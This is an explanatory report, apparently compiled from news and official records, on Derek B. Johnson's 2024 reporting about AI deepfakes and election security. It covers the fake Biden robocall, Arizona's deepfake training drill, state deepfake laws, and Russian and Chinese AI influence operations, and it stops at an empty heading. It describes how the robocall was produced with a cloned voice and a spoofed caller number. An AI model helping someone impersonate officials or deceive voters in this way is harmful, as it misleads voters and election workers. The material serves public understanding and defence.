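# Derek B. Johnson's reporting on AI deepfakes, disinformation and election security

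## Who is Derek B. Johnson, and what did election officials tell him to expect from AI in 2024?

Derek B. Johnson is a reporter at CyberScoop, a US cybersecurity news site. During the 2024 US election campaign he covered the use of artificial intelligence to deceive voters and election workers. His subjects included a fake phone call in President Joe Biden's voice, the drills states ran to prepare for similar fakes, and intelligence officials' briefings on how Russia, Iran and China were using the technology. By then anyone with a web browser could make a passable fake of a public figure, and many officials expected such fakes to cause trouble.

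Johnson started as a freelance technology journalist, writing for The Washington Post and several smaller titles. According to Roush, in *CyberScoop News hires Johnson as a reporter*, he then covered government IT policy as a senior staff writer at Federal Computer Week (FCW). He was later a senior reporter at SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, before CyberScoop hired him. CyberScoop lists his beat as cybersecurity, elections and the federal government. He has a bachelor's degree in journalism and a master's in public policy.

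He relies mostly on officials, whom he interviews or hears at conferences and government briefings, and on filings from courts and agencies. The phrase "told CyberScoop" marks an interview with his own outlet, while a plain "said" often comes from a panel or a speech. His main stories of 2024 on AI and the election, all for CyberScoop, were these:

- Late January: *New Hampshire robocall kicks off era of AI-enabled election disinformation*, on the fake Biden call.
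- Early February: *Deepfakes, dollars and 'deep state' fears*, from a conference of election officials.
- About March: *Training days*, on drills in Arizona and Minnesota.
- Spring: *Chinese hackers turn to AI to meddle in elections* and *After a sleepy primary season, Russia enters 2024 U.S. election fray*.
- Late April: *Democratic operative behind Biden AI robocall says lawsuit won't 'get anywhere'*, an interview with Steve Kramer, the man behind the call.
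- August: Johnson's report on a settlement with Lingo Telecom, a phone company that carried the call.
- September: Johnson's report on what intelligence officials made of AI in foreign campaigns.
- October: *Pennsylvania officials rebut false voter fraud claims from home and abroad*, which CyberScoop lists on his author page.

StateScoop, a sister site, also lists the first three under his name. Headlines should be treated separately from the articles because they can be stronger than the text. The full headline of *Training days* contains the phrase "voting chaos", which doesn't appear in the body, and Johnson himself warns there against overstating the threat.

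### Terms

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to make software that speaks in their voice. Johnson uses "deepfake" a little more loosely, for any AI-generated content that impersonates someone.

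Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive. An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, to shape what a public believes or how it votes. US intelligence officials distinguish this from election interference, by which they mean an attempt to disrupt voting or election systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which briefed reporters on foreign threats during the campaign, treated the two separately in its *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024). The update reported growing influence activity by foreign actors and, under a separate heading, no efforts to interfere in the conduct of elections. Johnson does not always follow this usage. In *Deepfakes, dollars* he writes that Russia and China were likely to shift their "election interference efforts" away from voting systems and toward influence on social media,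 which the intelligence agencies would no longer call interference.

Caller ID spoofing makes a call display a number that the caller does not own. STIR/SHAKEN is the set of protocols US phone carriers use to sign calls and vouch for the number displayed. The name stands for "Secure Telephone Identity Revisited and Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs" (FCC, 2024). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates US phone and broadcast networks.

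### What officials feared at the start of the year

On 30 January 2024 the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency that helps states run elections, held a summit with the University of Maryland. Johnson published his account the following week. Four of the people he quotes shared a panel on confidence in elections and election security, according to the EAC newsletter: Christina Worrell Adkins, the director of elections for Texas; Mark Earley, who supervises elections in Leon County, Florida; Sherry Poland of Hamilton County, Ohio; and Brendan Donahue of the US Postal Inspection Service.

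Johnson writes that 2024 was expected to be far worse for election administrators than 2020, without saying who expected it. The New Hampshire AI robocall had gone out nine days before the summit, and several officials told him it confirmed a worry they already had. Heider Garcia, the election administrator for Dallas County, Texas, thought everyone would have to prepare for such fakes, but his remedy was the existing one, to "point people towards the actual sources of information." Johnson paraphrases many of the others as admitting they could do little else.

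Adkins told CyberScoop that her "worst nightmare" was someone using an official's voice or image to give out wrong information. "My voice is all over the internet," she added. Garcia's remedy of sending voters to the official source works well when the fake is of a president or a candidate, but if the fake is of the election office itself, voters first have to work out which of two official-looking sources is real.

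Small offices are the least able to help them do so. *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security*, published in October 2023 by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, had already described the problem. Scammers could clone a voice from a clip shorter than 30 seconds, and election officials provide such clips whenever they explain procedures or results in public. Many of the country's nearly 10,000 local election officials have no support staff or press officer to put out a correction, and nearly half of all election offices have at most one full-time employee.

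The same article reported that Earley had told the Brennan Center AI could add to the frivolous public-records requests that had swamped election offices since 2020. Activists had until then sent identical requests to many counties, so the counties could coordinate one reply. Software that words each request differently would prevent that. The article also reported that David Triplett, the elections manager of Ramsey County, Minnesota, wondered whether all the talk about AI's power was itself feeding paranoia about elections.

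The other major complaint at the summit was a lack of money. The federal government had given states $150 million in election security grants over fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and Congress had approved a one-time $425 million in 2019. Johnson thought similar funding was unlikely in 2024. Representative Steny Hoyer, a Maryland Democrat, told him that votes on such funding had become partisan, which they had not been in earlier cycles. Officials added that money appropriated in 2024 would arrive too late for that year's election. The shortage affected preparation for AI because that preparation was mainly training, which costs money. Steve Hobbs, Washington's secretary of state, said he would like to spend federal money on "more robust exercises".

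Some federal help came as training and exercises rather than money. The press office of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states secure elections, told Johnson that in 2023 the agency had held 27 election-related tabletop exercises with states and counties, and 127 training sessions with more than 7,000 election officials. The totals cover cyber, physical and operational risks together, so they don't show how many officials had practised responding to a deepfake. CISA was also a more cautious partner than it had been in 2020, after federal agencies cut back their contact with social media companies about disinformation.

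Johnson's story has four headed sections, including one on AI and another on violence. He cites a Brennan Center survey in which 30% of election officials had personally experienced abuse, harassment or threats over the past year. A bomb threat emailed to Jennifer Scutchfield, Kentucky's assistant secretary of state, had just shut down the state capitol. Deepfakes added to the threats election officials already faced, which included fentanyl sent by mail. Donahue said his greatest concern was violence against officials and offices.

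### The Arizona exercise

Some states had already begun to rehearse. On 15 and 16 December 2023, the office of Adrian Fontes, Arizona's secretary of state and chief election official, ran a tabletop exercise, a drill in which participants make decisions in a simulated emergency. Johnson places it in a "bland hotel ballroom" in Phoenix, but the office's press release, *Arizona SOS holds first in a series of Statewide Elections Security Tabletop Exercises*, places it in Mesa, a neighbouring city. More than 150 election workers took part, according to Scripps News' *Arizona's secretary of state trains election officials on threats from AI deepfakes*.

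Johnson describes the fakes vividly but says little about how the game worked. The best guide to that is the organisers' own handbook, *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats*. Harris, Norden and colleagues (2024) wrote it for the Brennan Center, the Institute for the Future (a research group) and the Elections Group (a consultancy for election offices), which all helped to build the exercise. The slides that participants saw also survive in the Arizona Secretary of State's *Arizona Statewide Election Security TTX 2023* (2023).

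The event began with a deepfake video of Fontes welcoming everyone and wishing them luck, made with his consent from publicly available images. The audience still believed the video was real during the first afternoon's briefing, which included slides warning about deepfakes and the use of voice cloning in scams.

Participants then split into ten teams of eight to ten people, each running a fictitious county. The secretary of state's staff, law enforcement and vendors had their own tables. Each county team received $30,000 for "fortifications" such as anti-phishing training, multifactor authentication (a login that needs proof of identity besides the password) or backup communications. The organisers deliberately set the budget too low to buy everything. A team that bought anti-phishing training did not face the phishing attack, but might have no backup phones when it needed them.

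The first phase covered the six months before the election, with 15 minutes representing each month. The second covered Election Day, with four and a half minutes representing each hour. Facilitators gave each table a stream of "injects", pieces of news the team had to absorb and act on, delivered as videos in the style of news reports, simulated phone calls, and printed emails, articles and social media posts. People playing reporters came in with questions. Teams could not spend money once Election Day had begun.

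Many of the injects were AI fakes. The most dangerous one in Johnson's account was a phone call that used the cloned voice of an official from the secretary of state's office to ask election officials for the passwords to their voter registration databases. Other fakes attacked reputations. One video showed a local official speaking fluent German, which she had never learned, and another showed an official from a state election nonprofit throwing ballots in the garbage. An image made with Midjourney, a commercial image generator, showed Michael Moore, the secretary of state's chief information security officer, planting a bomb at the company that prints the state's ballots.

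The Anchorage Daily News' *In Arizona, election workers trained with deepfakes to prepare for 2024* (2024) adds several examples that Johnson leaves out. Teams received voicemails imitating the voices of the secretary of state's staff, which told them to keep polling places open because of nonexistent court orders. Synthetic voters called to complain that their ballots had not come. A false post under Fontes's name warned that immigration officers would be near polling places. Harris and colleagues say that all the AI tools were free or cheap and needed no special technical skill, which the training was largely meant to show.

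Accounts differ on when participants learned what was fake. Johnson writes that it took "serious prompting by the organizers" before the audience realised that the video it "had just seen" was fake, which suggests a quick reveal. Harris and colleagues state that for the most part participants did not learn which material was fake until the end of the second day, and the Anchorage Daily News reports that the real Fontes told them about the welcome video then. The later timing is more likely because it comes from the people who designed the exercise and fits the slides, which schedule a session on "How AI assisted the TTX" (tabletop exercise) shortly before the close. The timing affects how to interpret the exercise, because if the reveal came late, participants spent two days making decisions while misled about who was talking to them.

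They did adapt before anyone told them to. By the second day, many were asking callers for credentials and checking messages in group chats they had set up with the secretary of state's office and law enforcement. These habits became the main lessons, which were to agree on code words, call back on a known number, and confirm strange requests through a second channel. Multifactor authentication limits the damage if someone gives up a password anyway. The handbook also lists preparations for communicating with the public, including a .gov website, contacts with local reporters, and a practised routine for posting a correction to every official account in under 30 minutes.

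Little of this is specific to AI, and the organisers said so. Larry Norden, who directs the Brennan Center's elections work and co-wrote the handbook, told CyberScoop that he wanted officials to take home "basic things" that had always been part of security. He thought the exercise had moved the threat out of "the realm of science fiction". Dana Lewis, the recorder of Pinal County, took home a stronger lesson, "trust no one", after a deepfake showed her speaking German and Chinese. She began cropping the photos she posted online to show only part of her face. Constance Hargrove, the elections director of Pima County, told her staff to walk to her office and ask whether an odd email was really hers. Hargrove's rule is sensible and takes little effort. Lewis's reaction is closer to what Triplett had worried about, and an election office that distrusts every message would have its own problems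 on a busy day.

The only two witnesses Johnson names, Moore and Norden, both helped run the exercise. He does not report how many teams gave up a password or kept a polling place open, which would have been the most direct measure of the danger. The exercise shows only that inexpensive fakes could fool experienced election workers who had no reason yet to be suspicious. The EAC gave the exercise an award for innovation in election cybersecurity. Fontes's office later set up an advisory committee on AI and election security, which it described in the Arizona Secretary of State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) & Election Security Advisory Committee* (2025).

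### Minnesota and the other states

Minnesota used a more modest format in January 2024, when its secretary of state's office held a half-day training with representatives of 50 counties and several federal agencies. Short videos and guided discussion covered deepfakes alongside other disinformation, cybersecurity and physical threats, and Johnson mentions no attempt to fool anyone. Steve Simon, the secretary of state, told him not to think of AI as "some brand-new thing", because the best defences were still communication, coordination and trusted sources that voters know in advance. Bill Ekblad, an election security official in the state, explained the training's broad scope by pointing to past elections. Russia's operations caught administrators off guard in 2016, and in 2020 they prepared for a repeat but instead faced a wave of physical threats to election workers.

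Johnson presents both states as outliers, based on a CNN survey that asked election officials in all 50 states about their plans for deepfakes. Of the 33 states that responded, fewer than half cited specific trainings, policies or programs. Johnson reports this correctly, but the survey does not quite support his own conclusion that many officials would be "left in a lurch come Election Day". He omits that most of the states that answered described existing programs against general misinformation or cyber threats, according to the CNN story as ABC 17 News carried it. If Simon and Norden are right that the defences are largely the same, a state with a good general program and no deepfake policy may have been reasonably well prepared. The survey does not show how prepared the 17 states that did not answer were.

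### What became of the state deepfake laws

Officials also told Johnson about new laws. Hobbs had worked with Washington's legislature on a 2023 law that requires disclosure of deepfakes in election-related media and lets victims sue. Minnesota's law, from the same year, goes further by banning AI-generated content that impersonates someone without permission to influence an election within 90 days of the vote. Simon said it would let his office seek court orders to take deepfakes down. Governing reported a Brennan Center count of 14 states that enacted laws against misleading election deepfakes in 2024, most of which applied only from about 90 days before the election.

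A ban is more exposed to a free-speech challenge than a labelling rule, and Minnesota's ban soon drew two lawsuits. The courts have left it in force without deciding whether it is constitutional. The current status of Washington's law is harder to determine.

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos as "Mr Reagan", and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, filed the first Minnesota suit in September 2024. Their lawyers argue, in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), that laws of this kind punish political satire, which the First Amendment protects. The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop enforcement during the case. A district court refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal on 9 February 2026, as MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026) reports.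 The court ruled against Franson because she had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for the injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). That reason doesn't bear on whether the ban would survive a full trial.

X Corp., which owns the social network X, filed the second suit. Besides its constitutional claims, X argued that the law conflicts with Section 230, the federal statute that shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post. In July 2025 the court put the constitutional claims on hold until the Kohls appeal ended and let the Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). X then asked for an early ruling in its favour. The judge refused in December 2025 because X had not shown that the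 law could harm it in a way that gave it standing to sue, according to Law360's case summary, *X Corp. v. Ellison*.

A California case suggests what could happen once a court rules on the substance. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a state law that would have required platforms to remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates close to an election. X was among the challengers there too. The result does not carry over directly to Minnesota's law, which makes sharing the deepfake a crime rather than requiring platforms to remove it. But it does mean that the takedown orders Simon described to Johnson in early 2024 are less legally secure than they seemed at the time.

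## What did he find out about the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire?

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received an automated call in a voice like President Biden's, urging them not to vote. When Johnson first wrote about it, the public did not know who was behind it. His two later stories covered Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible, and Lingo Telecom's $1 million settlement. Official records support most of what he wrote but show that he got several details wrong. The criminal case against Kramer ended in acquittal in 2025.

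### Kathy Sullivan's account

Johnson told the January CyberScoop story through the experience of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Someone had spoofed her mobile number to make the robocalls. Biden was not on the ballot, after a dispute over New Hampshire's place in the primary calendar, and Sullivan was treasurer of a political committee asking Democrats to write in his name. She told Johnson that a relative texted her that Sunday to say a call had come from her or her husband. Then a voter rang to ask why she was sending him automated messages from Biden. Halfway through dinner, she noticed a dozen missed calls.

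Johnson's timings are slightly imprecise. He puts the relative's text late in the afternoon and the voter's call a few hours later. The FCC's *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024), the order that later fined Kramer, puts the voter's call at about 6:17 p.m., drawing on a complaint Sullivan wrote the next morning. Kramer had asked for the robocalls to start at 6:15.

In the recording, the fake Biden accuses Republicans of trying to draw Democratic and nonpartisan voters into their primary ("What a bunch of malarkey"). He asks listeners to "save your vote for the November election" and adds, "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." This falsely implied that voting in the primary would stop people from voting in November.

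Sullivan and her colleagues emailed supporters to warn them and alerted the press. Their lawyers reported the call to contacts they already had in law enforcement and the state attorney general's office, which announced an investigation on Monday. Sullivan thought those contacts had saved time. She had some experience, having been party chair in 2002 when Republican operatives jammed her party's phone lines during a close Senate race. She advised other campaigns to plan for fakes, "so you're not taking three hours to figure out what to say".

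Rex Booth, a former official at CISA and at the White House's cyber office, told Johnson the robocall was "the application of this technology at scale". Lindsay Gorman, a former White House adviser then at the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, called it "predictable and predicted" and doubted it would be the last. Johnson wrote that it appeared to be the first AI-generated audio disinformation aimed at American voters, though the headline refers to an "era" without that caution. He also thought the flat, robotic delivery might not have fooled people who knew how Biden talks.

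Booth's "at scale" needs some qualification, because the scale came from robocalling, which is old, while AI gave Kramer a voice that people might listen to. Starks (2024) pointed out in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* that the FCC had already fined two men and their company about $5.1 million for a voter-suppression robocall in 2020.

### How Kramer made the call

The FCC reconstructed the scheme from emails, texts and an interview with Kramer. Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey" because it was Biden's catchphrase. On the morning of Saturday 20 January, he emailed it to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. Carpenter used ElevenLabs software that turns text into speech in a chosen voice, and sent back two versions a little over an hour later. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 through the payment app Venmo.

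Johnson wrote in January that a voice clone usually needed about an hour of recorded speech and sometimes as little as three minutes. He gave no source for those figures, which were already higher than the Brennan Center's 30 seconds. Since the software has improved, under half a minute is a cautious estimate of what a clone needs now. The difference hardly mattered for Biden, who had decades of speeches online, but it matters more for the obscure candidates Johnson was worried about. He thought fakes of them would be harder to spot.

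Kramer then needed a phone number to display as the caller's. He told investigators that he wanted one with a New Hampshire area code, because people there would be more likely to pick up, and one that belonged to someone connected with the write-in campaign. He found Sullivan's name and number in the committee's filings with the Federal Election Commission.

Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to deliver the call. He sent it the audio, Sullivan's number and a list of likely Democratic voters, and told it to leave the message on answering machines as well. With his permission, the company added a last sentence in a different voice, telling people to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls, which helps explain the calls she got during dinner. Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of Life Corporation, a Texas firm under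 the same ownership, and Life passed the calls to Lingo, which put them onto the public phone network. In his August story, Johnson left out Voice Broadcasting and wrote that Kramer hired Life directly.

Investigators traced the calls through the phone companies' records, although Kramer had told Carpenter that nobody could trace a spoofed call. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) had publicly named Life and Lingo by 6 February. The FCC's order cites a reply from Life dated 7 February as evidence that Kramer was the client. Investigators therefore apparently had his name about two weeks before the public learned it on 23 February, when Carpenter told his story to NBC News.

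### Kramer's explanation

Kramer was in Europe when Johnson reached him by phone in April. He said he had meant the call as a warning about AI, and that it cost $500 and generated "$5 million of media exposure". He told Johnson he knew of no other $500 event that had led to so much regulation and debate.

Ramer (2024), in the Associated Press story *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden*, reports that Carpenter received $150 for the recording and that Kramer estimated his total spending at about $500, so the two figures are consistent. The rest presumably went mostly on delivering the calls, although Kramer gave no breakdown. The $5 million is also his own estimate, and he did not explain how he reached it.

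He had a point about regulation. On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover voices made by AI. According to the telecoms news site Telecompetitor, such calls are therefore illegal unless the recipient has agreed beforehand or an exemption applies. Starks linked the ruling to the danger that Kramer's call had shown. But the ruling clarified an existing law, which already covered prerecorded messages like Kramer's.

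It is unclear whether Kramer intended any of this. Sullivan told Johnson that Kramer was trying to "cover his tracks" after NBC exposed him. But some evidence favours Kramer. According to Sullivan's own sworn statement, he told her he had used her number because he expected her to "do the right thing" and alert the press. He said much the same to investigators. He also told Ramer he had planned to speak up after the South Carolina primary in late February.

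Stronger evidence suggests that Kramer did not intend the calls as a public service. On the Monday after the calls, he texted Carpenter a news article about them with the word "shhhhhhh", and according to Carpenter, Kramer asked him to delete their emails. Someone planning to reveal a public-spirited stunt would have wanted to keep those emails. Kramer was also working for Representative Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden in the primary. Johnson, citing NBC, reported that the Phillips campaign had paid Kramer's firm about $269,000 over 2023 and 2024 for ballot access and voter contact. The campaign denied any part in the call and cut ties with Kramer, who says he acted alone.

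Kramer also told Johnson that he had only asked Democrats not to vote in the Republican primary, where they could not vote anyway. Johnson wrote that the call did not specify either party's primary. The full script is less clear-cut, because it complains about Republicans luring Democrats into "their primary". But it then tells Democrats to save their votes until November, and Kramer sent it to likely Democratic voters, so his defence is hard to accept. Johnson also wanted to ask about the conversation with Sullivan, but Kramer hung up first and did not answer follow-up emails.

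### What Lingo vouched for

Johnson's third story, CyberScoop's *Telecom behind AI-powered Biden robocall agrees to $1 million FCC fine* (2024), turned from the fake voice to the fake number. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the first carrier to handle a call attaches a digitally signed statement of how much it knows about the caller, and the statement travels with the call. The recipient's carrier checks the signature and uses the statement, along with other information, to decide whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious. There are three levels:

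- **A, full attestation:** the carrier put the call onto the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's connection with the number displayed.
- **B, partial attestation:** the carrier put the call onto the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the number.
- **C, gateway attestation:** the carrier has no relationship with whoever started the call, as with many calls from abroad.

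Lingo signed the fake Biden calls at level A. It relied on a one-page form from July 2021, on which Life had ticked a box certifying that it would identify its own customers and had a verified association with the numbers they used. Lingo also cited earlier background checks on Life and 16 years of doing business with it. Nobody at Lingo checked whether Life or its client had any right to use Sullivan's number. By the definitions above, the calls qualified for a B at most. The A rating made other carriers less likely to block or flag them, though no one can know how many calls carriers would have stopped with a B.

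Johnson explains level A correctly but wrongly describes carriers as attesting to the FCC. They attest to each other, so one careless carrier can mislead the rest.

The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty against Lingo in May 2024 in its notice *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024). According to the telecommunications lawyer Dori (2024), it was the first time the agency had penalised a company under its STIR/SHAKEN rules. Lingo insisted in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024) that its actions had complied with all federal regulations and industry standards. In February it had told the FCC that a switch "inadvertently" signed the calls at level A, but in March it had defended the signature as company policy.

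Nathan Simington, a Republican commissioner, thought Lingo was probably right about the standards. Johnson quotes his complaint that the FCC was doing "back-door rulemaking through enforcement." His full argument, in *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington* (Simington, 2024), is that the FCC had left the details to an industry group and had never specified how thoroughly a carrier must check a number. In his view, it was now punishing Lingo for missing a standard it had only just announced, and other carriers still could not tell whether they all needed new contracts with their customers or what those contracts should contain.

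The FCC replied that the standard already existed. The industry document its rules rely on requires a "verified association" with the number, and the body that governs STIR/SHAKEN lists a level A signature on an illegally spoofed call as an example of an improper signature. Separate FCC rules already required carriers to know their customers and take effective steps against illegal calls. In the FCC's view, a blanket form that left all the checking to the customer could not count as verification.

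The FCC has the better argument about Lingo's conduct, since a form signed in 2021 could not verify a number that Kramer picked in 2024. But the same industry document lists a "business agreement" among the acceptable ways to verify a number, and a carrier could reasonably have been unsure how specific the agreement had to be. Simington concurred in the proposed penalty and asked the FCC to start writing clear rules at once. Johnson's story doesn't mention that he concurred.

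The settlement left this dispute undecided. Lingo paid half the proposed penalty and admitted only the facts about how it had signed the calls. It also agreed to check customers' identities against independent records and, according to the law firm Mintz (2024), to use level A only for numbers it had issued itself. In April 2025 the State AG Task Force (2025), a group of state attorneys general that pursues illegal robocalls, sent Lingo a second warning. The letter cites 120 suspicious calls carried by Lingo that a monitoring company had identified over six months. Lingo had signed them all at level C, which meant it was not vouching for the callers' numbers.

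### How many calls there were

Johnson reported two call counts from the consent decree, 3,978 and 9,581, and noted that they came from separate sections, but did not explain the difference. According to the FCC's May notice, there were 9,581 calls in all, and Lingo originated 3,978 of them. Other figures are also in circulation.

| Number | What it refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 | Calls Kramer first asked Voice Broadcasting about | FCC |
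| 5,000 to 25,000 | Early estimate by Nomorobo, a call-monitoring service | New Hampshire Department of Justice |
| 5,000 | People Kramer later said he had sent the message to | FCC |
| 9,581 | Calls made through Life's equipment, by Life's account | FCC |
| 3,978 | Calls Lingo originated, from its call records | FCC |
| 13,235 | Calls with Sullivan's number that Lingo later said it had signed at level A | FCC |

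The best-documented total is 9,581, but the last figure casts some doubt on it. Lingo reported that last figure just before the FCC issued its notice in May, too late for the agency to check, and it is larger than the supposed total. The FCC's August settlement, also titled *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), kept the older numbers.

Johnson made two small mistakes here. He wrote that "all those calls" carried level A signatures, but the settlement establishes this only for 3,978 calls. He also wrote that Lingo disclosed that number in May, but the company had supplied it on 27 March.

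### The charges, the fine and the lawsuit

Johnson ended the August story by writing that New Hampshire had charged Kramer with "13 felony and 13 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a political candidate." This treats two offences as one. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) lists 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, one of each for 13 voters who received the call. This matters because the felony, the far more serious charge, concerned the attempt to keep people from voting and did not depend on AI.

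A Belknap County jury acquitted Kramer of all charges on 13 June 2025, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports. By then he faced 11 counts of each offence. Each felony carried up to seven years in prison, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). Kramer admitted organising the call but argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, and so outside the voter suppression law, because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it. His lawyers also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict does not establish which argument worked. Both depended on the primary's odd status,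 and the second would be weaker in an election where the person imitated was on the ballot.

The FCC's case against Kramer did not depend on AI either. In September 2024 the agency fined him $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which bans displaying a misleading number with intent to defraud or cause harm. It verified a sample of 3,000 calls, started from its usual $1,000 per call, and doubled that because it considered his conduct deliberate and egregious. Simington dissented. CyberScoop's *FCC hits operative behind New Hampshire robocall with $6 million fine* reports that at the meeting the FCC's enforcement chief, Loyaan Egal, dismissed Kramer's talk of raising awareness as "deceptive and self-serving rhetoric."

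Kramer had 30 days to pay, after which the FCC could ask the Justice Department to collect. He never responded to the proposed fine and told Ramer after his acquittal that he would not pay it. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that he was still refusing to pay, and there is no public sign that the government has sued him for the money.

The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan voting-rights group, had more success in court than Kramer predicted. In April 2024 he told Johnson that the League and its fellow plaintiffs were "not going to get anywhere" with their lawsuit, and said he had not seen it. Johnson checked the court file and found that the plaintiffs' lawyers had tried seven times to serve Kramer in person. The suit relied on the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidating voters, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and state law. In March 2025 the judge refused to dismiss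 the case but denied a preliminary injunction. According to the League's case page, the judge found the request too vague and said the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm.

All three companies settled. Life and Voice Broadcasting accepted a court-approved judgment on 29 May 2025, according to the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025). They acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters" and promised to take steps to prevent a repeat. Kramer never appeared, and in November 2025 the court entered a default judgment against him on all four claims. It permanently barred him from running robocall campaigns that intimidate voters, according to Free Speech For People's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers.

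The judgment is a weak precedent because Kramer put up no defence, although the League of Women Voters called it a "landmark decision". The March 2025 ruling may be more useful to future plaintiffs, since Life and Voice Broadcasting had contested the case and lost that round. The court also awarded $22,500 to three voters who had joined the suit, and Kramer says he will not pay that either.

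## What did he report about foreign governments' use of AI in the campaign?

Between April and November 2024, Johnson described how Russia, Iran and China used AI to make propaganda faster and in more languages. He relied on intelligence officials, who held regular press briefings before the election, and on companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI. But the foreign operations that reached the most Americans mostly used older methods, such as hiring actors and paying commentators.

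### What Microsoft found in April

In his April story, *After a sleepy primary season, Russia enters 2024 U.S. election fray*, Johnson reported Microsoft's finding that Russian operations had increased over the previous 45 days, with the messaging app Telegram as a main channel. The increase was from a low base. Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024) found that foreign activity had started more slowly than in 2016 or 2020 and that the Russian campaigns focused on weakening American support for Ukraine.

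Microsoft's analysts doubted that AI had changed much so far. They wrote that the prediction of mass deception by polished deepfake videos "has not borne out". Fake news stories carrying a real outlet's logo, a trick Russia had used for years, drew several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video the analysts had assessed.

They also described when AI fakes had worked better. Authentic video with a little AI audio added was more convincing than a wholly invented scene, and fake audio generally had more effect than fake video. People were easier to fool on the phone or in direct messages, because nobody else was there to point out the flaws. People were also worse at spotting fakes of those they didn't know well, such as local election workers. That supports the fear Christina Worrell Adkins of Texas had described to Johnson in January, that someone might clone an election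 official's voice.

Microsoft sells AI products, so it had an interest in doubting the danger, and it published no viewing figures for its comparison with fake news stories. But intelligence officials reached much the same view in September.

Microsoft thought China was using AI more effectively than Russia, particularly for images, memes and videos. Johnson's other spring story on foreign operations was headlined *Chinese hackers turn to AI to meddle in elections*. Chinese-linked groups had used AI content around Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, and some of their accounts posed as American voters. The audiences seem to have been small. Two posts Microsoft reproduced as examples had about 3,000 views each.

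### Scattered audiences and a bot farm

The usual response to a foreign operation was to find its network of fake accounts and have the platform delete them. Cait Conley, a senior adviser at CISA, said at a conference in mid-2024 that such "whack-a-mole strategies" would no longer be effective, because there were more platforms and people kept moving between them and private chat channels. Johnson also cited an earlier comment by Clint Watts, who runs Microsoft's threat analysis centre, that some of the biggest sites were now "where certain tribes meet" and that voters were spread over eight or nine platforms. Johnson pointed out in CyberScoop's *U.S. election official* that this made things harder for attackers too. AI can easily rewrite a message for each platform, but attackers still need to find an audience there.

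In July, Johnson reported in CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm* that the Justice Department had moved against 968 X accounts run by affiliates of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. They used software called Meliorator, which could create false personas in bulk, write posts for them and imitate the tone of ordinary users. Some accounts replied directly to candidates for Congress while pretending to belong to people in their districts. The FBI also seized two internet domains, which cut off the email addresses the operators needed to register new accounts and pass X's checks. RT's head of communications responded to CyberScoop with a joke about growing tomatoes and strawberries on her own farm.

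This was the clearest case in Johnson's coverage of a foreign government using AI at every stage of an influence operation, though the accounts dated back to 2022. Johnson added that, according to Meta and OpenAI, Russian groups using generative AI had mostly failed to reach large audiences.

### Tenet Media

Paying Americans who already had followers gave Russia a more reliable way to reach people. In early September the Justice Department charged two RT employees with secretly funding and directing a US company. The indictment did not name the company, but several commentators who worked with it confirmed that it was Tenet Media, a right-wing outlet. The Russians used a fictitious investor to hide the source of the nearly $10 million, and the commentators said they had not known where the money came from.

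Johnson covered the case and a 6 September ODNI briefing in CyberScoop's *Intel officials expect more foreign influence efforts leading up to Election Day* (2024). Officials classed this and other Russian, Iranian and Chinese activity as influence rather than interference, and this time Johnson kept to their distinction. He also cited a post by Sebastian Gorka, a former Trump adviser, who wrote that Tenet's co-founder had offered him a job in 2023 and that he turned it down because she could not clearly explain who was paying.

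The scheme didn't need AI. ODNI described RT as trying to hide Russian narratives inside "authentic Americans' free speech", and real commentators with existing audiences suited that purpose better than invented ones.

### The September briefing

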